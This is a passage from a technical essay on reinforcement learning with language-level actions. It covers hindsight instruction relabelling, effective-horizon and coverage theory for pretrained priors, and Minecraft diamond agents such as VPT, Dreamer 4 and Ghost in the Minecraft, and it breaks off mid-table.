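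The instructions are phrased as questions, such as "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?" The controller must push objects around until the answer is yes. The team began with 600 instructions and used synonyms and paraphrases to expand them to more than 10,000.

Training relies on a *supervisor*, in this case a program with access to the simulator's record of where every object is. The supervisor does two things. It can list statements that are true of a scene, and it can check whether an instruction g holds in a state s, written Ψ(s, g) = 1 if it does and 0 if not. The controller's reward for a push is

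$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Psi(s_{t+1}, g) = 1 \text{ and } \Psi(s_t, g) = 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

so it earns a point only when that push made the instruction true.

An untrained controller rarely earns a reward. When goals are exact positions, an engineer can give partial credit for getting closer, but there is no good measure of how far a scene is from satisfying a sentence. Jiang and colleagues addressed this with *hindsight instruction relabelling*.

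1. The controller receives an instruction, say to put the red ball to the left of the blue one, and makes a push.
2. The supervisor finds every statement that was false before the push and true after it. Perhaps the push sent the green ball behind the cyan one.
3. The agent stores the push as it happened, with the original instruction and no reward.
4. It also stores a copy for each statement from step 2, with that statement in place of the original instruction and a reward of 1.
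5. It adds up to four more copies labelled with statements that came true later in the same episode, and discounts the reward by the number of pushes in between.

The controller then learns from all the copies. A failed attempt at one instruction becomes a successful example of another. The method adapts hindsight experience replay, an earlier technique that relabels a failed attempt with the state it reached. Jiang and colleagues found relabelling critical for good performance. Learning from images required more help, including a bonus of 0.25 for moving any object.

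The team tested whether the language mattered by giving other controllers the same supervision with the instructions encoded differently. One version gave each instruction its own number, so the encoding showed no similarities between instructions. This worked about as well as language for 600 instructions but got worse as the team added duplicates, whereas the language controller improved as it saw more wordings. Another version compressed each sentence into a list of numbers from which a decoder could recover every word, but the compression scrambled the structure that lets words recombine. A third counted the words and ignored their order. That controller learned faster at first but levelled off at about 8 instructions per episode, presumably because "red left of blue" and "blue left of red" contain the same words.

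The harder test used instructions the controller had not been trained on. One split held out a random 30% of the 600 instructions for testing. The other held out every instruction with the word "red" in its first half. Scores are the number of instructions completed per episode of 100 pushes.

| Instructions given as | Random split, training | Random split, test | "Red" split, training | "Red" split, test |
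|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 21.5 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 8.1 |
| Compressed code | 6.3 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| (Random pushes) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The language controller lost nothing on the random split. On the "red" split it lost 60% of its score but stayed far above random pushing. The compressed code lost 90% there and did little better than random pushing. So the language controller recombined words, but imperfectly, even in a world with five balls and one kind of sentence. The scores are averages over only 20 episodes, but the gaps are much larger than the reported spread.

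### A planner with 80 instructions

The planner worked on top of this trained controller. The team picked 80 instructions that covered the spatial relations between the objects, or 240 for a more varied version of the table with cubes and cylinders. The planner chose one of these instructions, the controller followed it for five pushes, and the planner chose again. Five pushes is about what the controller needed, since it completed 21.5 instructions per 100 pushes, or one every 4.7 pushes.

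The planner therefore regained control after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the controller had finished. *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had already described a more flexible planner, which worked through a list of instructions, could change the current subtask at any moment, and received a signal when the subtask ended. Jiang and colleagues considered a learned stopping rule but found that a fixed number of steps was enough for their tasks.

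Those tasks were to satisfy ten spatial constraints at once, line up the balls by color, and arrange four balls around a fifth. The agent received −10 at every step until all the constraints held, so partial progress did not improve its reward. The planner learned with Double DQN, a standard form of deep Q-learning. The team compared the whole system with three others.

- **Flat Double DQN**, which chose pushes directly, solved two of the three tasks. When the agents saw images instead of positions, it solved none.
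- **HIRO**, a hierarchical agent whose planner sets goals as numerical states, did not learn a reasonable policy on any task.
- **Option-Critic**, which tries to learn its options and the choice among them from the final reward alone, also failed on all three.

The agent with language solved all three tasks, both from positions and from images. The learning curves included the pushes used to train the controller, and one controller served all three tasks. On the more varied table, the planner could not learn from images and needed the true positions of the objects. Its training had not finished when the team reported the results.

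The failures of HIRO and Option-Critic are weaker evidence than they look. Jiang and colleagues wrote that hierarchical methods are hard to compare on equal terms. HIRO had worked for navigation with goals of two coordinates, but here its goals were ten numbers giving the positions of all the balls. The language agent used a supervisor, a program that had access to the whole scene and could judge every instruction, while Option-Critic and flat Double DQN did not. Only the tests with other instruction codes kept the supervision equal, and they covered only the controller.

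The planner treated the 80 instructions as 80 numbered actions, ignoring their wording, and had to learn what each one was useful for. The instructions helped by making its random behavior more productive. Random pushes almost never produced a finished arrangement, but random instructions earned noticeably more reward before the planner had learned anything, since each one moved the objects into some relation that the task might require. This fits the finding of Nachum and colleagues that hierarchy helps mostly through exploration. The two papers share an author, Shixiang Gu.

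Jiang and colleagues also tried their method on the crafting game from the work on sketches, where it learned from far fewer steps than the sketch learner. But that version used no sentences and had a separate network for each of its fewer than 20 skills. It also received a reward whenever a skill succeeded, which the sketch learner did not.

### Sentences that people wrote

Two other projects used sentences written by people. In *Learning with Latent Language* (2017), Andreas, Klein and Levine hid treasure on small maps, always at the same offset from some landmark within one task. The agent had to walk to the treasure, avoid water and dig. Its observations gave no indication that landmarks mattered, but descriptions written by human annotators did. The team used 250 training tasks with these descriptions and expert policies for the controller to imitate.

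The agent received no description of a new task. Instead, it drew 100 descriptions from a model trained on the annotators' sentences, tried each for ten episodes, kept the one that earned the most reward, and then adjusted the controller by ordinary reinforcement learning. After the search it quickly outscored an agent trained on the same tasks with learned codes in place of words, and the adjustment improved it further. Most of the 100 sentences described a plausible place for a treasure, so the sentence model acted as an early and very narrow prior, with a vocabulary of 74 words and only one kind of task. The score before adjustment was still imperfect, and Andreas and colleagues took this as a sign that the controller had overfit its training maps.

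Hu and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. They built a real-time strategy game, in which each side gathers resources, trains units and attacks, and had pairs of people play it against scripted opponents. One person gave instructions in free text, and the other controlled the units and was told to follow the instructions rather than try to win. The 5,392 games produced about 76,000 instructions, about 51,000 of them distinct. An average game lasted 16 minutes and contained 14 instructions, each covering roughly seven low-level actions, so the person giving instructions made about 14 choices while the other made about 100.

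The team trained an "instructor" network and an "executor" network to imitate the two roles. Against an agent that imitated the low-level actions directly, the pair won 57.9% of games and lost 30.5%. The win rate was 49.6% with an executor that treated each instruction as an unrelated label, and 54.2% with one that used the words but ignored their order. With only the 50 most common instructions to choose from, the pair won 47.8%, compared with 57.9% with 500. An instructor that treated instructions as unrelated labels did worse with 500 than with 250, much as the numbered instructions had failed to scale on Jiang and colleagues' table.

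These results bear on whether hierarchy helps only through exploration. Both of Hu and colleagues' agents learned from fixed recordings without exploring, yet the one with language won nearly twice as many games as it lost. Some of that gain may come from the 76,000 instructions, which contained extra information about what the players intended and which the agent without language never saw. The agent with unrelated labels had most of that information, but it won fewer games than the agents that could use the words.

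The agents also made mistakes that human pairs would rarely make. The instructor sometimes ordered an attack with units it did not have, and the executor sometimes acted without instruction, partly because some human players had done so. The best instructor chose from a fixed list of 500 instructions, and Hu and colleagues left writing new ones to future work.

### Why the planner still had to start from nothing

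Each of these systems relied on people to do much of the planning in advance. Human players, annotators or a program supplied the instructions, and somebody had made sure they fitted the task. Jiang and colleagues named this as a limitation of their method. Their instructions were specific to the table and gave the agent "a substantial amount of pre-defined structure". They suggested that an image-captioning model and a question-answering model could eventually replace the supervisor on real robots. The supervisor was also the main bottleneck in computing time in their experiments, and a controller that learned from images took six days to train.

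A longer list of instructions would have made the method more general, but it would also have made the planner's problem harder. The planner started with no information about which of the 80 instructions were relevant to a task, so it had to treat them all as equally promising, even "put the cyan ball behind the green one" when the task was to line up colors from left to right. Double DQN then had to learn each instruction's value from rare rewards. Free text would have made the problem harder still, since most strings of words are not instructions.

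Jiang and colleagues tried to free the planner from the fixed list of instructions by having it act through what they called a language model. This was a small generator network, trained on 10,000 sampled instructions with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, that turned ten numbers into a sentence. The planner learned to choose the numbers, and the controller carried out the resulting sentence. The researchers wanted nearby numbers to produce related sentences so that the planner could search smoothly. They therefore avoided architectures such as GPT, which model the probability of text and do not provide a small space of numbers to search.

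The generator performed about as well as a fixed list on one color-ordering task. The comparison favored the generator, because the fixed-list agent used the weaker form of experience replay that suited the generator instead of the one from the main experiments. The generator also tended to leave out whole kinds of sentence, so the planner could not use some of the controller's skills. Jiang and colleagues described the results as promising but the difficulties as significant, and expected better language models to help. Their model was trained only on instructions for moving objects around a table. It could produce instructions the controller could follow, but it did not help the planner choose among them for the task at hand.

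## Grouping steps versus knowing which steps are plausible

When Jiang and colleagues put a planner on top of their controller, each of the planner's actions lasted five pushes, and it had only 80 actions to choose from. People who argue for language-level actions tend to merge these two changes, but the changes have very different effects on how hard a task is to learn. The planner also lacked the prior about which steps are plausible that a pretrained language model provides.

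### The same search in larger pieces

Suppose an agent has A primitive actions and a task takes T of them, so there are A^T possible sequences. If the agent bundles every c steps into one action, it makes only T/c choices. But each choice is now among A^c bundles, and the number of sequences is

$$(A^c)^{T/c} = A^T,$$

exactly as before. On the table with five balls there are 40 possible pushes, so ten pushes allow 40^10 sequences, or about 10^16. Two choices among the 40^5 = 102,400,000 bundles of five pushes allow the same 10^16.

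The planner had a smaller search because it chose among 80 instructions instead of all 102 million bundles of five pushes. Over 50 pushes, it had about 10^19 sequences of instructions to search, while a flat agent had about 10^80 sequences of pushes. The flat agent's search would be as small as the planner's if it considered only about 2.4 of the 40 available pushes at each step, since 2.4^5 is about 80.

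These counts exaggerate the gain somewhat, because many sequences of pushes leave the balls in the same places. For example, two pushes on balls that are far apart can come in either order. Also, the researchers, not the planner, restricted the search by picking 80 instructions to suit the tasks. Eighty badly chosen instructions would have shortened the search just as much but might have excluded the solution.

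A prior restricts the search more gently, leaving every sequence possible but making most of them very unlikely. Here, too, grouping tokens into turns changes nothing by itself, because the probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model assigns 99% probability to each token in one particular 6,000-token transcript of the invoice repair, the probability of producing that exact transcript is 0.99^6000, or less than 10^-26.

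That number makes the repair look much harder than it is, because the agent does not have to reproduce one particular transcript. It can name its variables differently or read the files in another order and still fix the bug. Its chance of success is the total probability of all the transcripts that succeed.

### Putting a prior into the effective horizon

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) presents a formal measure of learning difficulty that shows how much that probability matters. The paper starts from a simple algorithm called GORP, for environments in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. GORP chooses one action at a time. For each choice, it tries every sequence of the next k actions m times, lets a fixed *exploration policy* finish each attempt, and keeps the first action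 of the sequence with the best average return. The exploration policy can act at random or be pretrained.

This takes T²A^k m time steps, which equals T²A^H if H = k + log_A m. The *effective horizon* is the smallest H that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. In the worst case it is about as long as the real horizon T, but in many games it is far shorter. It also predicted the learning speed of two standard deep-learning algorithms better than earlier bounds did.

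Laidlaw and colleagues prove an upper limit for tasks without negative rewards in which the action that looks best after this lookahead really is the best:

$$H \le k + \max \log_A\!\left(\frac{Q\,V^*}{\Delta^2}\right) + \log_A\!\big(6\ln(2TA^k)\big).$$

When k = 1, Q is the expected return if the agent takes one action in a state and then follows the exploration policy, V* is the best possible return from that state, and Δ is the gap in Q between the best action and the next best. The maximum is over the states that an optimal policy visits.

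Now suppose that exactly one sequence of T actions earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns nothing. After the right first action, the exploration policy completes the sequence with probability q, so Q = q. Any other first action earns nothing, so Δ is also q, and V* is 1. The fraction is q/q², or 1/q. At later steps fewer actions remain, so the chance of success is at least q and the fraction is no larger. The first step therefore sets the maximum, and

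$$H \le 1 + \log_A(1/q) + \log_A\!\big(6\ln(2TA)\big).$$

The condition about the best-looking action holds whenever q is above zero, because only the right action has a positive Q. Uniform random play has q = 1/A^(T−1), which makes the first two terms add up to T. This agrees with Laidlaw and colleagues' result for the same example. With a prior, the main terms depend on the starting success rate instead of T.

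The table gives the first two terms for ten possible actions. In the last row, the reward is 1 for each correct action until the first mistake. The terms in that row come from Laidlaw and colleagues' example. The third term adds 1.7 for a task of 100 steps and 1.8 for a task of 1,000 steps.

| Task and exploration policy | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One rewarded sequence, random play | 100 | 1,000 |
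| One rewarded sequence, prior with q = 0.05 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| One rewarded sequence, prior with q = 10⁻⁹ | 10 | 10 |
| Reward for every right step, random play | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The second row depends on the generous assumption that q stays at 0.05 over 1,000 steps. A prior that finishes a 100-step task 5% of the time gets each step right about 97% of the time, but it would need about 99.7% to do as well over 1,000 steps. At 97% per step, q falls to about 10^-13 and the entry rises from 2.3 to 14. So length still matters, but only through the steps that the prior might get wrong.

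H also doesn't translate directly into a number of attempts. With 100 steps and q = 0.05, the limit is about 912,000 attempts, because GORP repeats its whole search at every time step. An agent whose prior already gets the first action right could instead sample attempts until one succeeded and then replay it, with an even chance of success within 14 attempts. H is more useful for comparing tasks and priors than for estimating how many attempts an agent needs.

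Effective horizons also can't be compared directly when the unit of action changes, so a short horizon measured in turns doesn't necessarily mean a much smaller search. If the agent in the first row groups its steps in fives, its effective horizon drops from 100 to 20. But it now has 100,000 possible actions at each choice, and 100,000^20 is still 10^100. GORP saves only a factor of five, because it repeats its search at 20 points instead of 100.

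With turns there is a more basic problem, since GORP tries every possible first action. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible turns of 200 tokens. The agent has to draw even its first action from its prior. Laidlaw and colleagues analyse a variant of GORP that does this, but its guarantee gets worse by a factor of

$$\max_{t,s,a} \frac{1}{A\,\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where π is the exploration policy. If the least likely of ten actions has a probability of 0.001, the limit grows 100-fold. A language model gives almost every possible string a probability near zero, and that is what makes its prior valuable, so this guarantee is of no practical use for one.

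The evidence for the effective horizon with pretrained policies comes from games. Laidlaw and colleagues started a standard algorithm from such policies in 82 environments and report that the measure accurately predicted the change in learning speed. The policies had learned from human play or similar environments and used the games' ordinary actions. Like the pretrained keyboard policies for Minecraft, they had a prior but did not use language or long actions.

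### How well a base model covers good answers

A theory for language models should count samples, because a model draws its actions without ever listing them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, developed one for the setting where a whole response is a single action. The pretrained model, π_ref, receives a prompt x and draws a response y, which earns a reward. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

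$$J(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where J is the average reward and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the pretrained model. The number β sets how much that movement costs. If π* is the best policy under this objective, the *coverage coefficient* is

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose 5% of the model's responses to a prompt are correct and β is small. The best policy puts nearly all its probability on the correct responses and keeps their relative probabilities, so each becomes about 20 times as likely. The coefficient is therefore about 1/0.05, the same 1/q as in the effective horizon. It doesn't matter whether the model could write a fix in one way or a thousand, because the coefficient depends on the total probability of being correct. The invoice repair, with three choices,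 each among four equally likely options, would have a coefficient of about 64.

Foster and colleagues count two costs, the samples an algorithm draws from the model and the responses whose reward it checks. They prove that an algorithm designed for every task with a coefficient up to C must either check at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\right\}$$

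samples. Here d is the number of features that describe a response. When d is large and β is small, the coverage coefficient sets the price.

They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose number of samples grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. It draws many pairs of responses from the pretrained model, checks the rewards only when a pair differs in some new way from those already checked, and then fits a reward model to the results. The number of checks does not depend on coverage, so a good prior mainly saves computation. That saving matters most when checks are quick, such as when a program can run tests. If each check takes an expert an hour, choosing well what to check could matter more than the prior.

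The theory assumes that only the last layer of the network learns, on top of fixed features. Foster and colleagues think that removing this assumption is perhaps their most important open question.

One of their results favors smaller steps. If the best policy doubles the probability of the right move at each of 30 turns, the coefficient for the whole run is 2^30, about a billion, but the largest ratio at any one turn is 2. They describe an algorithm that works backwards from the last step and does an amount of work that depends on the per-turn ratio. It must be able to return to earlier points in a run and try again, and the best policy must have a simple form at every step, which in effect means that the features of an unfinished response show how promising it is. Foster and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the algorithm requires much more work in other respects. Still, it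 runs against the idea that fewer, larger decisions are always easier to learn.

The coverage coefficient depends on the single worst prompt and response. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replaced it with a probability that forgives rare failures. Their *coverage profile* of a model π̂ against a policy π that gives good answers is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

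the share of good answers that the model makes at least N times too rare. They apply it to *Best-of-N*, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the profile at N = 100 is 0.03, drawing about 100 responses loses around 3% of the achievable reward, up to a constant factor. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work.

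Pretraining is usually measured by how well a model predicts text, and the prediction error summed over a whole sequence generally grows with length. If that total determined success, the number of attempts needed would grow exponentially with the length of the answer. In their main theorem, Chen and colleagues show that pretraining can produce good coverage even when the total is very large. Their bound on the coverage profile depends on the complexity of the model and the number of training examples, with no explicit term for length. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the prediction gap grew in proportion to length but coverage did not change. During training, the gap kept shrinking while coverage sometimes got worse, so a model that predicts text better does not necessarily provide a better prior.

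For a simplified kind of language model, they prove that the average coverage profile after training on n sequences is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_*^2}{n\log N}} + \frac{B^2}{n},$$

where B limits the size of the features. The quantity σ*² adds up, over all the tokens, how much each token's features vary given the text before it. Chen and colleagues interpret it as an effective sequence length, a count of the tokens that are hard to predict. If 40 of the 6,000 tokens in the invoice repair were hard to predict, and each contributed 1 to the sum, the first term would need 150 times fewer training sequences than if all 6,000 were. This comes close to a formal version of the claim that only a few choices matter. But σ*² counts every unpredictable token, so the name of a variable can weigh as much as the decision about which file to edit.

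### What longer steps change without a prior

Grouping steps does have benefits that counting sequences doesn't capture. Jiang and colleagues' planner learned the value of each action from its own estimate for the next state (*bootstrapping*). As with the walks in the corridor, longer actions shorten the chain of estimates. For a reward that comes after 50 pushes, the chain shrinks from 50 links to ten. Errors accumulate along that chain. If every update overestimates by 0.01 and there is no discounting, the first estimate is 0.5 too high with single pushes and 0.1 too high with instructions. Having to learn separate values for 102 million bundles would far outweigh this benefit, so the shorter chain helps overall only when the list of actions is short or when what the agent learns about one bundle carries over to others.

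The number of calls to the model also falls. An agent that called a language model for every key press in the invoice repair would make 24,000 calls, which would take more than 13 hours at two seconds each. Thirty calls take a minute, plus the time to generate longer outputs. Fewer calls can make an otherwise unaffordable agent affordable to run, but they do not make the right repair more likely.

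An agent that takes longer steps usually has fewer chances to react. The identity counts sequences that the agent fixes in advance, and an agent that looks at the result of each step before taking the next can do more than any fixed sequence allows. Jiang and colleagues' controller looked at the table before every push, so their planner lost little by bundling. A script that a language model sends as one turn reacts only where the model has written a check into it.

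### When the right answer is almost absent

If q is effectively zero, a prior and longer steps both give almost no help. Foster and colleagues prove their lower bound with a task in which one hidden response earns a high reward and the pretrained model hardly ever produces it. An algorithm can either search the model's parameter settings, which takes a number of samples exponential in d, or draw responses until it finds the hidden one. With q = 10^-9, the second option takes about a billion draws, whether each response is treated as one long turn or as thousands of single tokens.

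A prior can be worse than none. In the 100-step task with ten actions, random play has a 10% chance of picking the right action at each step. A pretrained policy that gives each right action only a 5% chance lowers q from 10^-99 to about 10^-129. Even a model that always gets the routine steps right has a q of only 10^-9 if it gives the one unusual step a probability of 10^-9.

Chen and colleagues assume that the training data cover the task, and write that otherwise there is "little hope" that pretraining will produce good coverage. Their guarantee weakens as correct answers become rarer in the data. For example, if 10% of the responses in the data are correct, a 1% coverage failure in the model can reduce the reward by 10%.

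A low success rate does more harm when an easy partial solution is available. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' constructions, a wrong first action gives a reward of 0.75 immediately, while the single right sequence gives 1 at the end. If the prior completes the right sequence 5% of the time, GORP with one step of lookahead chooses the 0.75, and more attempts make this wrong choice more likely. To avoid this, it has to look far enough ahead that the prior can finish the rest of the sequence more than 75% of the time.

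More informative rewards can make up for a missing prior. In the last row of the table, random play has an effective horizon of only a few steps because every right action adds to the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the effective horizon stays just as short when the agent receives the same total only at the end of the episode. Learning is therefore hard when the reward is all or nothing, even though a late reward is not a problem in itself. If the invoice agent's score were the number of tests that pass, a run that fixed the display but broke the spreadsheet export would earn more than a run that fixed nothing, and the agent could learn from the difference even if it had never completed the repair.

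## Getting a diamond in Minecraft by key presses, skills and programs

Researchers have tested agents on getting a diamond in the video game Minecraft, using either key presses or programs, with or without prior knowledge. This task offers the best chance to separate the effect of longer actions from the effect of prior knowledge. Players start empty-handed in a randomly generated world of blocks and gather materials to build tools. Diamonds lie deep underground, and a player can mine one only after making several tools in the right order.

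### From bare hands to a diamond

To get a diamond, a player first collects logs from a tree and turns them into planks, then uses the planks to make sticks and a crafting table. At the table, three planks and two sticks make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. The player uses the stone to make a furnace and a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore, unlike the wooden one. The furnace smelts the ore into ingots for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. A player who dies or drops a tool may have to go back several steps.

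Minecraft updates 20 times a second, and an agent that plays as people do chooses a primitive action at every update, or *tick*. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe each action as the up or down state of 23 keys plus one of 121 mouse movements, which gives about a billion possible actions per tick.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) timed proficient human players. The median player needed 50 seconds, or 970 actions, to make a crafting table, and 2.3 minutes, or 2,790 actions, to make stone tools. Their best-known figure, 24,000 actions, is less reliable. It refers to a diamond pickaxe, one step beyond the diamond, and is the length of a 20-minute game at 20 ticks a second. Fewer than half of the players had the pickaxe by then, so the median is above 24,000 but otherwise unknown. OpenAI, where Baker's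 team worked, gives the figure as an average on its website, and Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap use it as the average for a diamond. It is still about the right size, since Dreamer 4, the agent built by Hafner's team, took 20.7 minutes on average, or about 24,800 ticks, in the few games where it found a diamond.

Few of those ticks involve a decision. A player facing a tree makes one choice, to cut it down, and then holds the attack button for 60 ticks to get one log. Baker and colleagues point out that an agent that presses or releases the button at random manages this with probability (1/2)^60, or about one in 10^18. An agent that keeps holding the button with 99% probability at each tick succeeds 55% of the time.

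### Five systems and two factors

DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*) learned to play from scratch. It trains a *world model*, a network that predicts what each action will lead to, and practices inside those predictions. Dreamer 4 also practices inside a world model, but it learned only from recordings of people playing. VPT learned to press keys from online videos, then improved by trial and error.

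In the other two systems, a language model decides what the character does. *Ghost in the Minecraft* uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to choose from a short list of named actions. Voyager writes programs for Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library that controls a Minecraft character. Voyager saves these programs in a growing library of skills while an automatic curriculum sets its goals, according to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026).

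| | Chooses an action every tick | Chooses programs or named actions |
|---|---|---|
| **No pretraining** | DreamerV3 (with crafting as single actions) | none |
| **Pretrained** | VPT, Dreamer 4 | Voyager, Ghost in the Minecraft |

The empty cell matters because an agent that learned from scratch to use the named actions would show what those actions contribute without a prior. In *Ghost in the Minecraft*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote that they knew of no reinforcement-learning model that used such actions, and they left the idea to future work.

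The systems also differ in how much help the game interface gives them, a point that the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes about agents in general. A language model that calls ready-made game functions gets different support from an agent that uses the keyboard and mouse, so a fair comparison has to account for which part of each system does what.

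| System | Experience with the game | Choices per game | Help from the interface | Games with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1,400 hours of its own play | up to 36,000 (30 minutes) | one-step crafting, inventory as data, faster block breaking | 0.01%, disputed below |
| VPT | 70,000 hours of web video, then 194,000 hours of its own play | up to 12,000 (10 minutes) | none | almost 20% |
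| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recorded human play | up to 72,000 (60 minutes) | a fixed list of 25 sub-goals | 0.7% |
| Ghost in the Minecraft | wiki text and a few practice games per sub-goal | at most 30 model calls per sub-goal (10 minutes) | scripts for path-finding, searching and crafting, faster block breaking | 67.5% |

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap list 270,000 hours of web video for VPT and say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data. Baker and colleagues collected 270,000 hours, but they filtered out unsuitable footage and labelled only the remaining 70,000, so the ratio is closer to 28. The 194,000 hours of trial and error match the 14 billion frames that Baker and colleagues report, and amount to about 22 years of continuous play.

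The 0.01% for DreamerV3 comes from Zhu and colleagues. Hafner and colleagues instead measured the share of trained agents that ever find a diamond, and reported that DreamerV3 finds one reliably. The two reports are hard to reconcile. If every game lasted the full 30 minutes, an agent would play 2,800 games in 1,400 hours, and at 0.01% only about one agent in four would ever find a diamond. The true rate is probably higher than 0.01%.

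### What a prior does for an agent that presses keys

VPT is the best evidence about the prior's effect, because Baker and colleagues changed the starting point for learning and kept the keys, rewards and game length the same.

Videos on the web show what players did but not which keys they pressed. The team therefore paid people to play for about 2,000 hours and recorded their keys. It used these recordings to train a network to work out each action from the frames before and after it, and the network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. This network then labelled the web videos, and a second network learned from them to predict a player's next action from the earlier frames only, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. The second network could cut down trees and occasionally make a crafting table. It made 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for human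 players.

The team then trained agents by reinforcement learning in ten-minute games, rewarding them for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

- An agent that started from random weights earned almost nothing. It sometimes collected sticks by breaking leaves, but never learned to gather logs reliably.
- The agent that started from the video-trained network learned everything up to mining iron ore and making a furnace. It never learned to smelt the ore.
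- A third agent started from the same network after extra training on videos of the first minutes of a game. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games, found a diamond in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players who were trying to make a diamond pickaxe managed these in 57%, 15% and 12% of games.

All three agents faced up to 12,000 choices per game, so a shorter horizon cannot explain the difference. Baker and colleagues think the second agent got stuck because the video-trained network was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. A prior gives almost no help when the right behavior is nearly absent from it. The intermediate rewards did not replace a prior, since the first agent had them too.

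To preserve the prior during reinforcement learning, the team also penalized the agent for moving away from the pretrained network, with the same kind of KL term that Foster and colleagues analyse. Without this penalty, the agent learned to collect logs and make planks, sticks and crafting tables but got no further, probably because it forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe before it could learn that the skill was useful.

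Training on more video produced a better prior. Among smaller networks trained on different amounts of data, only those given more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables. After further training on people building houses, the network made stone tools only if it had first been trained on the full 70,000 hours.

Baker and colleagues report that, before VPT, other groups had found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute games, using simpler actions that made exploration easier. VPT found them about 200 times as often, in less time, with the ordinary keyboard and mouse. The groups used different learning methods, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the prior, but simpler actions did not make up for the lack of a strong one.

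### Sub-goals at the keyboard

Dreamer 4 makes it possible to test the effect of a plan while the agent still presses keys. During evaluation, the agent works through a fixed list of 25 sub-goals written by the researchers, from "mine ten logs" to "mine a diamond". It receives each sub-goal as a number, not a sentence. At 24,000 ticks per diamond, a sub-goal lasts about 1,000 ticks on average.

A plan like this affects learning because Dreamer 4 uses a discount factor of 0.997 per tick. A reward 24,000 ticks away shrinks by a factor of about 10^31, while a reward 1,000 ticks away keeps 5% of its value. Training rewards each sub-goal separately, so the agent can learn about furnaces without waiting for a diamond.

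Hafner and colleagues tested several simpler agents that copy human play and do not practice in the world model. The agents differed in whether they received the list of sub-goals and whether they started from the pretrained world model or from scratch. Each percentage below is based on 1,000 one-hour games.

| Agent that copies human play | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no sub-goals | 8.8% | 0.0% |
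| From scratch, with sub-goals | 53.8% | 0.6% |
| Pretrained, no sub-goals | 38.4% | 0.1% |
| Pretrained, with sub-goals | 89.4% | 16.9% |

Pretraining and sub-goals both helped, and sub-goals helped slightly more with the stone pickaxe. Neither alone did much for the iron pickaxe, which agents made in six games (0.6%) with one factor and one game (0.1%) with the other. With both, they made it in 169 games. This fits the idea that an agent has to know both what to do next and how to do it. The comparison is imperfect because pretraining covered all the recordings, while the agents trained from scratch saw only the parts where a player completed one of the tasks.

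None of these four agents found a diamond. After practicing inside the world model, the full Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 7 of 1,000 games, and its iron-pickaxe rate rose to 29%.

Hafner and colleagues also trained a policy on top of Gemma 3, an open model from Google trained on text and images from the web. With the same list of sub-goals, it made an iron pickaxe in 11.2% of games, against 0.6% for the agent trained from scratch, so a general prior helps even when the agent never acts through words. It did worse than the world model, which had learned only from Minecraft recordings, and it found no diamonds despite any knowledge of them Gemma had from text.

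### Structured actions against keyboard and mouse

*Ghost in the Minecraft* gives a language model actions that match the way it describes a plan. Its GPT-3.5 planner breaks the goal into a tree of sub-goals, using recipes and text from a Minecraft wiki. For each sub-goal, it then writes a list of *structured actions*, such as `explore`, `approach`, `mine`, `dig_down` and `craft`, with arguments that name an object and a tool. To choose these actions, the team had the model break 3,141 Minecraft tasks into steps, merged the steps that did similar things, and kept the most frequent ones. The team then wrote a script for each action by hand.

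In Sutton and colleagues' terms, the scripts are options. `approach` can start when the object is visible, walks there using the standard A* path-finding algorithm, and stops when the agent is less than two blocks away. `explore` searches the surface square by square, or digs tunnels underground, for up to 10,000 ticks. If an action fails, the planner gets a message with the reason and writes a new plan from that point.

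The team compared this design with agents that press keys and with a learned keyboard controller from DEPS, an earlier system that pairs a language-model planner with such a controller. Each game lasted at most 12,000 ticks. The figures are success rates in percent.

| What turns the goal into actions | Crafting table | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
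| VPT, key presses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 20 |
| DEPS controller, key presses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model, key presses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
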